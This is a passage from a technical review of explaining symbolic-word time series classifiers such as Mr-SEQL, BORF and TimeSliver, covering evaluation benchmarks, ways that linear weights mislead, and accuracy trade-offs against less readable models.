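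The scores also differed between classes of the same dataset, and the replacements that worked best overall often produced the largest differences. Baer and colleagues think the networks had learned to associate certain values with certain classes. If a network associates zeros with one class, replacing the important part of a series from that class with zeros may strengthen the prediction, and the map then gets a poor score even if it marked the right place. They point out that in earlier work with 16 replacement strategies, at most about 60% of the series changed class on most datasets.

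A small word model can produce the same effect without any such association. Suppose a series scores −0.2, plus 0.8 if it contains the word A, and a positive score means Gun. Removing A from a Gun series lowers its score from 0.6 to −0.2 and changes the decision to Point. A Point series has no A to remove, so it stays Point unless an alteration creates A. The test can therefore confirm a correct map for Gun but not for Point, because the classifier recognises Point by the absence of A.

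Baer and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the average score. With two classes, the penalty is half the difference between their scores. If a map scores 1 for Gun and 0 for Point, the average is 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 and the adjusted score is 0. The penalty reflects a difference between the classes that the average doesn't show. But a map that scored 0 for both classes would get the same adjusted score, so it is better to print the score for each class as well.

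They did not test a symbolic classifier. The study by Nguyen and colleagues averages over four replacements, which reduces each one's influence. It does not report the classes separately, so classes that the test can hardly affect could partly explain the low score of Mr-SEQL's map.

### Series with known answers

*Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025), a follow-up by the same team, looks for the cause using artificial series. The researchers choose where the classes differ in these series, so they can compare a map directly with those places.

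*XTSC-Bench* (Höllig, Thoma and Grimm, 2023) is a collection of these tests. It contains 60 datasets with one channel and 60 with several, all with 50 time steps. Each series starts as random noise, a wave or a similar process. The benchmark then adds a constant to a chosen region for one class and subtracts it for the other. The region may cover less than 5% of the time steps or more than 30%, and its position varies in some datasets.

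XTSC-Bench uses two scores to measure how well a map finds the region. Suppose the region has five points. If three of the map's five highest-ranked points lie inside it, the rank accuracy is 0.6. If the map's values add up to 10 and those inside the region add up to 4, the mass accuracy is 0.4. Comparing the two scores can reveal a map that ranks the right points first but puts most of its total value outside the region.

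Artificial data also provide better replacement values. Zero or an average may be meaningful in a time series, so XTSC-Bench replaces values with new ones from the process that generated the series. It then checks whether replacing the groups of points with the largest total importance changes the output the most. It also measures how much the map changes when the series changes slightly, and how many points the map highlights.

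Höllig and colleagues tried eleven explanation methods on neural networks and found that none was clearly best. The methods located the region less well in series with several channels. The benchmark does not include a symbolic classifier, but Nguyen and colleagues used ten datasets from the same family, with a region of either 15 or 5 points out of 50. They measured the match with F1 over time points instead of series. The table shows four of the ten datasets, each named after the process that generated its series.

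| Region and process | Mr-SEQL's accuracy | F1 of its own map | F1 of SHAP on Mr-SEQL | F1 of a random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points, autoregressive | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| 5 points, autoregressive | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| 5 points, NARMA | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.21 |
| 5 points, Gaussian process | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

In the second and third rows, Mr-SEQL classified the series perfectly, but its map located the region less accurately than a random map did. The classifier must have used the region, since the classes differ nowhere else, and SHAP located it fairly well. This is the clearest evidence that the map can be at fault rather than the words.

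Wide windows are probably part of the problem. If the shortest window has 16 points, as in the published settings of Mr-SEQL, every word covers at least 11 points outside a five-point region. But a map that coloured only one 16-point window containing the region would reach an F1 of 0.48, so the overlap of many words, or the rule for colouring them, must have lowered the score further.

The last row shows why matching the known answer is not the same as being faithful to the classifier. Mr-SEQL's accuracy there was 0.51, about what a coin flip would give, so it had learned almost nothing. Yet its map matched the known region better than in the two cases where the classifier was always right. The known region is where the useful information is, but a classifier may miss that information or need only part of it.

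These datasets may also put SAX at a disadvantage. SAX ignores a window's level, so a SAX classifier can detect the region only through windows that include its edge. A faithful map of those windows has to colour points outside the region, and the benchmark counts these as errors. A model that gives one weight to each raw value avoids this problem when the region stays in one place. Nguyen and colleagues included such a model, and its map had F1 scores of 0.92 and 0.91 on the datasets in the second and third rows, but its mean explanation power on the 15 real datasets was only 0.39.

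### Few recent tests include symbolic classifiers

Most new work on explaining time series classifiers concerns neural networks. *MIX* (Tran, Doan and colleagues, 2025) explains deep networks by combining time and frequency views of the series. *TimeSliver*, whose maps were tested this way, is also a neural network, although it uses SAX-style letters.

*Unified Time Series Explanations via Amortized Optimization and Instance-level Multi-Expert Knowledge Distillation* also deals with deep networks. For each series, it compares maps from a pool of methods and picks the one with the best combined score for faithfulness and robustness. The choice is only as reliable as that score, and Baer and colleagues' results suggest that users should check whether a different replacement value would favour a different map.

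*Robust Evaluation of Attribution Methods for Explainable Time Series Classification*, a 2025 doctoral thesis from University College Dublin, continues the work on explanation power and adds two case studies, one with motion sensors and one with video. Experts confirmed that the test had identified the important stretches. The main figures for symbolic classifiers still date from 2023 and cover only Mr-SEQL's map. Neither that study nor the one from 2020 tested the maps of SAX-VSM, MrSQM or BORF, which assign their colours by different rules or from different words and could do better or worse.

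## When do the weights mislead?

Weights are easy to misread, even when a program assigns each one to the right place in a series. Neuroscientists know this problem well, since many of them read the weights of linear classifiers as maps of the brain. In *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Linear Brain Decoding*, Kia, Vega Pons and colleagues (2017) write that such maps are hard to interpret because the features are strongly correlated, the signal is weak compared with the noise, and there are very many features. Word counts often have the same problems.

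### Words that occur together

If two words always occur together, with the same count in every series, the training data can't show which of them matters. If the classifier needs a total weight of 1 for the pair, the sum of the squared weights is 1 when one word gets all the weight and 0.5 when each gets half. Ridge regression penalises this sum, so it divides the weight equally. An L1 penalty uses the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 either way, so the program may keep one word and drop the other. A small or missing weight therefore does not show that a pattern is unimportant.

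The weights mislead more often when the words come from several resolutions. If a dip produces a word at each of twelve window lengths, ridge regression might give each word a weight of 0.1. The word for a spike that only one window length detects might get 0.3 and rank first, although the dip's twelve words together add 1.2 to the score.

Words that almost always occur together can even get weights with opposite signs. For example, A and B might occur together in every Gun series, while a single Point series contains A without B. Weights of −4 for A and 5 for B would then give every Gun series a score of 1 and that Point series a score of −4. Someone who read the weights separately would take A as strong evidence for Point, although it occurs in every Gun series. Ridge regression discourages this solution because it penalizes the sum of the squared weights, which is 41 here, but a weak penalty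 may not prevent it.

Le Nguyen and colleagues print a small example model, built from a single SAX resolution, in which the words overlap heavily. Its five negative weights belong to "ccccbb" (−0.014), "cccbb" (−0.012), "ccbbddb" (−0.011), "cccbbd" (−0.010) and "cccbbdd" (−0.006). All five words occur within the stretch "ccccbbddb", so a series that contains it loses 0.053 from its score, nearly four times the largest of these weights. The five words may therefore describe one event rather than five separate reasons.

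The best remedy is to add up the contributions of words that occur together, or of all words at the same place, because the totals avoid much of the instability of individual weights. For a pair of words that occur together, the total is 1 whether their weights are 0.5 and 0.5, 1 and 0, or −4 and 5. *Visual features as stepping stones toward semantics*, a study of how the brain represents objects, notes that correlated predictors don't harm a model's performance but make its weights less stable.

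Recent measurements on other kinds of model support this. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) describes a method that calculates SHAP values for groups of related channels over stretches of time. On each of four datasets, the researchers explained one series ten times with different background sets and compared the maps. The grouped maps stayed very similar on all four, while KernelSHAP's, from a general-purpose version of SHAP, changed the most. The methods differ in more than grouping, so this does not prove that grouping caused the improvement. WindowSHAP and TSHAP, which were also relatively stable, work on stretches instead of single points too.

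### Words that cancel noise

A word can have a large weight even if it is equally common in both classes. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain this with two measurements:

x₁ = signal + noise

x₂ = noise

The best score is x₁ − x₂, which removes the noise and leaves the signal. Both measurements get weights of the same size, although x₂ contains no signal.

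The same can happen with words. Suppose drawing the gun makes one small bump in a series, and so does every jolt of the camera. Word A occurs once at each bump. Word B, from a longer window, occurs only at the jolts, which are equally common in both classes.

| Series | Jolts | Count of A | Count of B | Score (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gun 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Gun 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
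| Point 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Point 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Point 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the score classifies all six series correctly. The count of A alone would not, since it is 1 in both Gun 1 and Point 2. In Gun 3, A contributes 3 and B contributes −2, which makes the jolts look like evidence for Point. SHAP values mislead in the same way, because B's count in Gun 3 is one above average, so its SHAP value is −1.

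Statisticians call a feature like B a suppressor. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give a medical example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. A disease may depend on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model uses age to correct for that rise. They warn that an expert who sees a suppressor highlighted may reject a model that is working properly. Tests that alter the highlighted points don't catch the misreading, because the classifier responds to suppressors. For example, removing both occurrences of B from Gun 3 would raise its score from 1 to 3.

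Adding up the contributions at each point works in the camera example if both words colour the same points. Each jolt then gets 1 from A and −1 from B, which cancel, so only the draw keeps its colour. This method fails when the noise and the signal appear in different places. For instance, if a classifier compares brain activity before and after a stimulus, both periods can get large weights even though only the later one contains the response.

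An uninformative feature can also get the larger weight. In another example by Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, the classes differ only in the first of two channels, but the best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight. The first channel alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the class, the second alone 0.04, and the weighted sum 0.92. In two-channel examples like this one, the ratio of the weights depends on the noise:

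size of w₂ / size of w₁ = size of the noise correlation × (noise in channel 1 / noise in channel 2)

If both channels have the same noise (standard deviation within a class) and that noise has a correlation of 0.1, the uninformative channel gets only a tenth of the other's weight. Word counts are somewhat correlated by construction, because noise that produces more of one word leaves fewer windows for the others.

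### Correcting the weights

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues propose a correction that replaces each weight with a measure of how the feature varies with the score:

corrected value = covariance of the feature and the score / variance of the score

The covariance is the average product of two quantities' deviations from their means. In the camera example, A's covariance with the score is 0.25, B's is 0, and the variance of the score is 0.25. The corrected values are therefore 1 for A and 0 for B, which matches how the series came about.

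They tested the correction on 100 artificial datasets, each with 1,000 measurements from 64 channels. The signal made up 10% of the data, a distracting process 60% and other noise 30%. The table shows how closely different values matched the signal's true pattern across the channels, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

| Values | Correlation with the true pattern |
|---|---|
| Weights without a penalty | 0.44 |
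| Weights with an L1 penalty | 0.65 |
| Weights with a squared penalty | 0.76 |
| Corrected values, for all three classifiers | 0.96 to 0.99 |

The uncorrected weights were large in one corner of the grid where only the distracting process was active. They were large there in every repetition, so stable weights can also be misleading.

The correction assumes that each feature is a multiple of the signal plus noise uncorrelated with the score. This is only roughly true of word counts, and less so of words that the model records as present or absent. The score must also capture the signal well. If the classifier is poor, noise in the score spreads to the corrected values, so Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues suggest checking its accuracy on new data before interpreting them. The correction also needs enough data to estimate the covariances. GunPoint has only 50 training series, and a word model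 for it may have thousands of features.

With so many features, a classifier can fit the training labels almost perfectly. Its scores then hardly differ from the labels, and a word's corrected value becomes little more than the difference between its average counts in the two classes, which doesn't require a classifier to calculate. Two classifiers that gave the same scores using different words would get the same corrected values, and a word with a weight of zero could get a large corrected value. Because the corrected values show which words go with a class and the weights show how the classifier calculates its scores, an explanation should print each word's average count in both classes next to its weight. A large weight with nearly equal averages suggests that the word may be a suppressor.

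Martin and Haufe (2026) object in *cc-Shapley* that any measure that considers features one at a time misses combinations. For example, if a series belongs to Gun when it contains exactly one of two words, each word alone may be equally common in both classes. A linear classifier can't learn that rule from the two words either, so the objection matters less here than for neural networks. But the correction hides B's role in the camera example, where the classifier needs B to tell Gun 1 from Point 2.

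### Averages near a breakpoint

With an alphabet of four, SAX separates its two highest letters at 0.6745, so segment averages of 0.67 and 0.68 get different letters. A window with normalised averages of −1.20, −0.15, 0.67 and 0.68 becomes the word "abcd", a steady rise. If noise swaps the last two averages, the word becomes "abdc", a rise followed by a fall. The two curves would look the same on a plot, but the classifier may have a positive weight for one word and a negative weight for the other.

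We can roughly estimate how often this could happen by assuming that the averages follow the standard normal distribution and that noise shifts each one independently by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.05.

| Word length | Alphabet size | Chance that at least one letter changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6% |
| 8 | 3 | 21% |
| 4 | 4 | 16% |
| 16 | 4 | 49% |

Mr-SEQL's sixteen-letter words would change about half the time, but a five-letter sub-word such as "cbaab" would change only about 19% of the time. An alphabet with an even number of letters also has a breakpoint at zero, close to many averages, and an odd number avoids this.

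Combining several resolutions is a partial remedy. Windows of different lengths group the values into different segments, so an average near a breakpoint at one resolution will often be well away from it at another. If twelve words share the weight of a dip and one changes, the score loses roughly a twelfth of the dip's contribution instead of all of it. But with twelve words, it is more likely that at least one changes, so a person who compares two nearly identical series word by word will find more differences.

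*CoLaX* (2026) shows how to measure this kind of stability, although its explanations do not use symbolic words. It alters series slightly, keeps only those whose predicted class stays the same, and compares the explanations before and after.

| Alteration | Average rank correlation of the maps |
|---|---|
| Added noise | 0.99 |
| Scaling by 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.99 |
| Shift by 1 to 5 points | 0.96 |

After a shift, the sets of highest-ranked points overlapped by only 0.72. This may be because the pattern had moved, in which case the map should have moved too. Scaling would be an uninformative test for a SAX classifier because it does not change the words. Noise would be the important test. A test of a word model should include the series whose class changes, since a letter with a large weight may have flipped in them. The test should also move the map back after a shift before comparing.

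### A different list after each run

Methods such as MrSQM, which choose words and resolutions partly at random, can give a different explanation after each run on the same data. Spinnato and colleagues class SAX-VSM, Mr-SEQL and BORF as deterministic. For each resolution, MrSQM chooses among 24 combinations of word length and alphabet size. If all are equally likely, a second run has only about a 4% chance of using the same combination for a given window length. Two runs may therefore share hardly any features even if they detect the same movements, so it makes more sense to compare the places and shapes than the words.

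*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) proposes repeating the whole process for the same question while changing the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. Training and explaining use separate seeds, so researchers can find out which step causes the differences. They then estimate how often two runs differ by more than a chosen amount. For example, ten runs give 45 pairs, so if 9 pairs differ by more than that amount, the estimate is 0.2.

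*A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), a thesis on neural networks for online courses, compares explanations for 100 students in each of four courses, using five seeds for the network and five for the explanation method. Changing the seed used to train the network altered the importance of the features considerably. Changing the explanation method's seed altered it much less, and in two courses hardly at all. A linear word model gives exact contributions, so its explanations vary only because of training, or because the program samples a background set for SHAP values.

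Even a deterministic method's weights depend on which series it was trained on. To measure this for GunPoint, a researcher could fit the classifier a hundred times, each time to 50 series drawn at random from the training set with repeats allowed, so that each draw contains about 32 different series. A stretch whose weight has the same sign in 95 of the hundred models is a safer finding than one whose weight does so in 60.

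### Long lists and mixed shapes

Even a stable model may have more words than anyone can read. MrSQM keeps up to 500 sub-words per resolution, so ten resolutions can give 5,000 weights. Printing only the largest weights may not help much, because they can be close in size. In the GunPoint model of Le Nguyen and colleagues, the ten largest range in size from 0.066 to 0.054, so the tenth is still 82% as large as the first and there is no obvious place to end the list. If a series contained 200 words with equal contributions, a list of ten would cover 5% of the total. An explanation should include the share of the total that its listed words cover.

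An L1 penalty shortens the list of words by setting many weights to zero. But Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues point out that a few weights can be enough to extract a signal present in many features. A short list therefore does not mean that the classes differ in only a few ways. In their simulation, the L1 weights matched the true pattern less well than those with a squared penalty. Merging words that occur together also shortens the list, but without discarding any contributions.

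A single word can also stand for very different shapes. With two-letter words and an alphabet of three letters, the steady fall 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and the brief pulse 0, 0, 8, 8, 0, 0, 0, 0 both give "20", because each has a higher average in its first half. If most training windows with this word are steady falls, the medoid that BORF draws will probably be one too, even when the series being explained contains a pulse. To explain a single decision, the program should also draw the part of the series that produced the word.

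Longer words separate the two shapes, because the fall becomes "2200" and the pulse becomes "0200". But longer words are also more likely to change when values are near a breakpoint, so describing the shape more exactly makes the explanation less stable.

Losing the order of the words can also make the weights misleading. A word has the same weight wherever it occurs, so a bump at the end of a GunPoint series can get the colour that the classifier learned from bumps at the holster. If two classes differ only in the order of a dip and a spike, the classifier has to rely on windows that include both, and the map may colour the quiet stretch between them. WEASEL's word pairs help, but they enlarge the list because 256 possible words make 65,536 possible ordered pairs.

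### What the classifier uses and what causes the outcome

Even a weight that is stable and correctly located describes an association in the training data. Martin and Haufe show how far that can be from a cause with an invented blood test for diabetes, before which the patient has eaten breakfast:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 (if the patient has diabetes) + noise

The noise has a standard deviation of 10. If a patient's glucose reading is 130 after a breakfast with 20 grams of carbohydrates, diabetes is likely, because the formula predicts 93 without diabetes and 133 with it. If the reading is 130 after 100 grams, diabetes is unlikely, because the formula predicts 125 without it and 165 with it. A good model therefore treats carbohydrates as evidence against diabetes, even though a large breakfast doesn't protect anyone from the disease and only offers another explanation for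 the high reading.

Their remedy changes Shapley values to measure what a feature adds if someone had set the other features to their values, rather than only observed them. Carbohydrates then get no importance, as they should. But the calculation requires a diagram of what causes what, which the data alone can't generally provide. For word counts this diagram would be hard to draw, because overlapping windows share points and nobody can set the count of one word without changing any others.

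Changing a highlighted feature may change only the classifier's output. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues compare this to treating a symptom, which may not affect the illness that produced it. In GunPoint, an actor who learned to stop the hand at the holster would remove the dip at the end of a Point series. The classifier might then choose Gun, although the hand would still be empty. To test whether changing the highlighted part of a jump helps, a coach would have to ask some athletes to change it and check whether they stumble less often than the others.

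## How much accuracy does a readable model give up?

A readable classifier can only use features that people can interpret, so it may be less accurate than one that can use any feature that helps. In comparisons on public archives, the difference in accuracy is often only a few percentage points, but it depends on the type of data and on how carefully the researchers set up each method.

### Close behind a large ensemble

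Le Nguyen and colleagues compared Mr-SEQL with 21 other classifiers on the 85 datasets then in the UCR archive. Their baseline was a nearest-neighbour classifier with dynamic time warping (DTW), which stretches two series to line them up before measuring the distance between them. They chose how much stretching to allow by cross-validation.

| Classifier | Mean accuracy compared with tuned DTW, in percentage points |
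|---|---|
| HIVE-COTE (ensemble) | +8.7 |
| Mr-SEQL with SAX and SFA words | +7.9 |
| WEASEL | +7.3 |
| ResNet (neural network) | +6.5 |
| Shapelet Transform | +6.2 |
| SAX-VSM | −1.8 |
| Fast Shapelets | −5.3 |

HIVE-COTE combines 38 classifiers, yet a single linear model came within 0.8 points of its accuracy. Across all the datasets, their ranks did not differ by a statistically significant amount. When Le Nguyen and colleagues looked at each type of data separately, HIVE-COTE was significantly better only on motion data, by 1.5 points.

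Mr-SEQL was also cheap to run. On the cropped and resampled jumps, training and prediction took 102 seconds, compared with 307 for WEASEL and almost four hours for ResNet. HIVE-COTE had not finished training on the jumps after five hours, when the researchers stopped it. (The programs were in different languages, so these times reflect the quality of the code as well as the methods.)

### What SAX words can do alone

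The Mr-SEQL model in the table used SFA words as well as SAX words, and SFA words are hard to read. A fully readable model has to leave them out, so the accuracy lost by doing that counts too. Le Nguyen and colleagues report this loss only as ranks among eight versions of their method, where 1 is the best.

| Type of data | Datasets | SAX only | SFA only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric devices | 6 | 1.50 | 4.83 | 2.67 |
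| Simulated | 6 | 2.75 | 3.67 | 1.75 |
| Heartbeats | 7 | 2.93 | 2.57 | 1.71 |
| Sensors | 16 | 3.34 | 3.16 | 2.22 |
| Motion | 14 | 3.79 | 3.11 | 1.93 |
| Image outlines | 29 | 4.17 | 3.24 | 2.59 |
| Spectra | 7 | 4.50 | 3.93 | 3.36 |
| All, weighted by number of datasets | 85 | 3.59 | 3.35 | 2.35 |

SFA did better than SAX on motion and image outlines, and SAX did much better on electric devices. Overall the two were close, and a model combining them was about one rank ahead of SFA alone and 1.2 ranks ahead of SAX alone. With a total of 20 representations, a mixture of SAX and SFA still made fewer errors than 20 of one kind, so the combined model wasn't ahead only because it had more words to choose from.

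Adding SFA words to the SAX model made it less accurate on the electric device datasets, possibly because appliances switch on and off abruptly. A single-point spike contains every frequency equally, so an eight-letter SFA word for a 64-point window keeps at most about an eighth of the spike's variance, while a 16-letter SAX word keeps about a quarter. With only six of these datasets, the drop in accuracy could also be chance.

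A model can drop a rank by misclassifying one more series or a hundred more, so ranks don't show how much accuracy it gives up. On the jump data, the versions using SAX, SFA or both had comparable error rates, so a coach would have given up almost no accuracy by choosing the readable SAX version.

### BORF against newer rivals

Spinnato and colleagues tested BORF in 2024 on the 128 datasets in the UCR archive and 30 from the UEA archive, a companion collection of series with several channels. BORF uses only SAX words, so its results show more directly how much accuracy a readable model gives up. The table compares BORF with some competing methods.

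| Rival | Median difference in accuracy | Mean difference | Datasets where the rival did better | Datasets where BORF did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRocket-Hydra | +0.02 | +0.04 | 109 | 27 |
| RDST (shapelets) | +0.02 | +0.03 | 103 | 35 |
| ROCKET | +0.02 | +0.02 | 100 | 41 |
| Shapelet Transform | 0.00 | −0.01 | 71 | 75 |
| Mr-SEQL | −0.01 | −0.04 | 45 | 104 |
| Nearest neighbour with DTW | −0.06 | −0.08 | 32 | 120 |
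| SAX-VSM | −0.38 | −0.39 | 5 | 152 |

MultiRocket-Hydra, the most accurate classifier in the study, combines two methods that use random filters. The median accuracy gap between it and BORF, which uses readable words, was 0.02, and the mean gap was 0.04. BORF's mean accuracy was 0.80, so it made about 20 errors per hundred series, about a quarter more than the roughly 16 made by MultiRocket-Hydra. BORF was at least as accurate on 49 of the 158 datasets, so it makes sense to try the readable model first and measure the gap on one's own data.

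Hydra, one of the two components, also counts patterns, recording how often each random filter matches the series best within its group. Its median lead over BORF was only 0.01, so counting patterns does not by itself seem to reduce accuracy much.

BORF had the shortest median time for training and prediction, at 1.3 seconds on 32 processor cores. Hydra's median was only 0.2 seconds longer, which is a statistical tie. BORF's mean time was 299 seconds, mostly because of two datasets with at least 100 channels and very short series. Without those two, the mean would have been 28 seconds. On the 45 single-channel datasets with more than 500 points, BORF was both faster and more accurate than Hydra.

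### Why SAX-VSM did so badly

SAX-VSM's mean accuracy was 0.31 below that of nearest neighbour with DTW in the 2024 comparison, but only 0.018 below a tuned version of the same baseline in the earlier one. The datasets differed, but the settings are a more likely reason for the change in the gap.

The earlier result comes from a version of SAX-VSM that searches for good settings on each dataset. Spinnato and colleagues ran SAX-VSM with the Python library pyts. For all models, they used "default library hyperparameters or values proposed in the respective papers", but they don't list the values. Senin and Malinchik propose a search rather than fixed values, so Spinnato and colleagues probably used the library's defaults for SAX-VSM on every dataset.

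SAX-VSM uses a single resolution, so a bad choice greatly reduces its accuracy. If the words are too short, nearly every word appears in both classes and gets a weight of zero. If they are too long, a new series may contain none of the words in either class's dictionary. The bag of patterns also uses a single resolution, and the researchers also ran it through pyts. It did even worse, with a median 0.43 below BORF's. BORF and Mr-SEQL combine many resolutions, so they depend much less on any one choice. The figure of 0.38 is a poor estimate of what SAX-VSM can achieve with tuning, though it is a good reason not to use the method untuned.

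### Comparisons from 2026

More recent results suggest that the accuracy lost to readability varies with the kind of data. *A Time-Aware Bag-of-Receptive-Fields for Interpretable Irregular Time Series Classification* compares eight methods, including ROCKET and two neural networks designed for irregular data, on 15 irregular datasets. The readable method, I-BORF, had the best average rank for accuracy (3.80), so readability did not visibly reduce accuracy on these datasets.

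Results for readable models are less favourable on series with several channels. Pandey and colleagues compared TimeSliver, their neural network with symbolic input, with other classifiers on 26 datasets from the UEA archive. The table gives some of the mean accuracies in percent.

| Method | All 26 datasets | Electrical signals from the body | Motion | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeSliver | 75.6 | 66.9 | 90.9 | 55.2 |
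| InceptionTime (neural network) | 74.3 | 60.3 | 96.4 | 61.6 |
| WEASEL+MUSE (SFA words) | 72.3 | 55.7 | 88.3 | 51.8 |
| ROCKET | 70.2 | 53.8 | 90.1 | 48.7 |
| Nearest neighbour with DTW | 69.7 | 45.4 | 88.1 | 63.3 |
| Mr-SEQL | 69.2 | 52.3 | 87.8 | 47.6 |

Mr-SEQL was 5.1 points behind InceptionTime and did no better than nearest neighbour, which it had beaten easily on the UCR archive. Part of the reason may be that word counts lose the timing between channels, but WEASEL+MUSE has the same limitation and was only 2 points behind InceptionTime.

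### Shapelets

Shapelets are the main alternative for people who want a readable model, because they show the user a piece of an actual series instead of letters. The Shapelet Transform finds many shapelets and measures the distance from each series to each shapelet, which is the smallest distance between the shapelet and any stretch of the series of the same length. An ordinary classifier then uses these distances as features. For example, without normalisation, the shapelet 0, 3, 0 is at distances of 3.7, 1 and 3.7 from the three stretches of the series 1, 0, 2, 0, 1, so the feature is 1.

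With such a model, the user could learn that the hand's path in a GunPoint series comes very close to a particular recorded dip, which is easier to understand than "cbaab". The distance also changes gradually. If the peak of the series rises from 2 to 2.1, the distance falls from 1 to 0.9, whereas a SAX letter either stays the same or changes to another letter. But the user has to judge how close counts as a match and, unlike a word count, the smallest distance does not show how often the pattern occurs.

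Searching for good shapelets is slow. At the median, the Shapelet Transform took 571 seconds longer than BORF and was about as accurate. Fast Shapelets uses SAX words to shorten the search, but it was among the least accurate methods in the comparison by Le Nguyen and colleagues. The Random Dilated Shapelet Transform (RDST) relies more on random choices and lets shapelets skip points. It took only 11 seconds longer than BORF at the median and was significantly more accurate, so SAX words are not the most accurate readable features.

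Spinnato and colleagues object that randomness changes the explanation from one run to the next, a problem BORF avoids. A user would need to run RDST several times to find out which shapes keep appearing.

### Explaining an accurate model afterwards

Another option is to keep the most accurate classifier and explain its decisions from the outside. *timeXplain* (Mujkanovic, Doskoč and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to do this for any time series classifier. The program cuts a series into slices, replaces some of them and records how the classifier's output changes. The replacement can be zeros, averages, random noise or the same slice of another series. After many trials, it fits a linear model that gives each slice a SHAP value.

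The rule used in the experiments divides a GunPoint series into 30 slices of five points. There are over a billion ways to switch 30 slices on and off, so the program tries 1,000 random combinations. The user learns, for instance, how much points 126 to 130 raised the probability of Gun, but not which shape the classifier detected there.

timeXplain can also remove bands of frequencies, or change the mean and standard deviation of the whole series. Removing frequency bands could help to explain a classifier like WEASEL, because "the slow waves mattered" is easier to understand than a list of SFA letters. But the user has to choose the right view. Mujkanovic and colleagues warn that removing a spike also changes the frequencies in the series. If the classifier relies on those frequencies, a map of time slices will mark the spike, even though the classifier never looked for one.

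They also show that two classifiers can reach the same answer for different reasons. For one Gun series, WEASEL relied mainly on the drawing movement, and the Shapelet Transform on the absence of a dip at the end. Mujkanovic and colleagues compared the explanations of eight classifiers, using up to 33 datasets and five series from each. For most pairs of classifiers, the median correlation between their time maps was below 0.40, and WEASEL's maps did not closely resemble those of any other classifier. A readable model trained alongside an accurate one therefore can't be used to explain the accurate one's decisions, even when both predict the same class.

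LASTS, the method in *Understanding Any Time Series Classifier with a Subsequence-based Explainer*, explains a classification with a saliency map, example series and rules. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses series and rebuilds them, to generate variations on the original series, and the classifier labels each one. The examples include variations that kept the original class and others that changed it. One that changed class might show that the classifier would have labelled the same movement Gun without the final dip. A small decision tree, trained on the variations, provides rules about which shapelets or SAX words must or must not occur.

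The paper suggests the map for managers who have little time, the examples for planners who ask "what if" questions, and the rules for engineers who watch for particular shapes. The rules use words to explain an unreadable model, but they describe the decision tree, which imitates the classifier only for series similar to this one, whereas BORF's explanation lists words that the classifier itself counted.

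*CoLaX*, from November 2026, concerns patterns whose meaning depends on the rest of the series. A spike in a heart trace may be normal during exercise but worrying at rest. A linear word model gives the spike's word the same weight in both cases, unless the window is long enough to include signs of exercise. CoLaX trains a separate network to learn typical short patterns and a summary of the whole series, then uses both to propose stretches that may matter. It replaces combinations of these stretches with straight lines and calculates each stretch's Shapley value from the original classifier's output.

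On four artificial datasets, CoLaX scored 30% higher on average than the strongest rival on AUPRC, which measures how well a map ranks the points known to matter above the others. A perfect ranking scores 1. The researchers designed these datasets so that the same pattern mattered in some series but not in others, which suits CoLaX. All the classifiers it explained were Transformers, a type of neural network.

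The final map shows the size of each stretch's effect but not its direction, so the user can't tell evidence for the class from evidence against it. CoLaX also alters only the stretches its own network proposes, so any other stretch gets no importance even if the classifier relied on it.

### TimeSliver: letters inside a neural network

TimeSliver tries to avoid the choice between a readable model and an explanation from outside. It is a neural network built so that its score splits into one part for each stretch of the series. It works in four steps:

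1. It slides a short window along the series, and a learned filter turns each stretch into a few numbers.
2. It replaces every value with a letter for its height, and records the share of each letter in each stretch.
3. For every pair of a letter and a learned number, it multiplies the share by the number in each stretch and adds up the products over the series.
4. It multiplies these sums by learned weights and adds them up to get a score for each class.

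In an invented example, a series of five points has the letters a, a, b, b, c. The window covers four points, and the filter gives one number for each position of the window.

| | Share of a | Share of b | Share of c | Learned number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points 1–4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Points 2–5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −1 |
| Sum of the products | 0.75 | 0.5 | −0.25 | |
| Weight | 1 | −0.5 | 0.8 | |

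The score is 0.75 − 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.3. The first stretch contributes 2 × (0.5 − 0.25) = 0.5 and the second contributes −1 × (0.25 − 0.25 + 0.2) = −0.2, which together account for the whole score.

TimeSliver's published maps rescale these exact contributions. For each letter and learned number, the program separates the stretches that support the class from those that oppose it, then divides each product by the largest one on the same side so that a few large values can't dominate the map. In the example, the first stretch gets 1 for support and 0.5 for opposition, while the second gets 0.5 and 1.8. Support minus opposition totals −0.8, although the score is +0.3.

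The parts add up to the score whenever the program skips the division, because support minus opposition then equals the exact contribution of each stretch. The proof by Pandey and colleagues also requires that every stretch support the class, or that every stretch oppose it, but this condition is unnecessary. In their tests on four artificial datasets, skipping the division lowered the average AUPRC from 0.96 to 0.945, a small loss for an explanation that accounts for the whole score.

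The exact split also requires the last step to be linear, and it may not always be. For the machine-fault dataset FordA, one filter and one linear layer of the stated sizes would need about 5,400 parameters, but the published model has 8,280. The split still holds if the extra parameters belong to the first step, but not if they form a non-linear layer at the end. According to an appendix, a "fully connected neural network layer" near the end detects products of distant values, which a single linear layer could not do.

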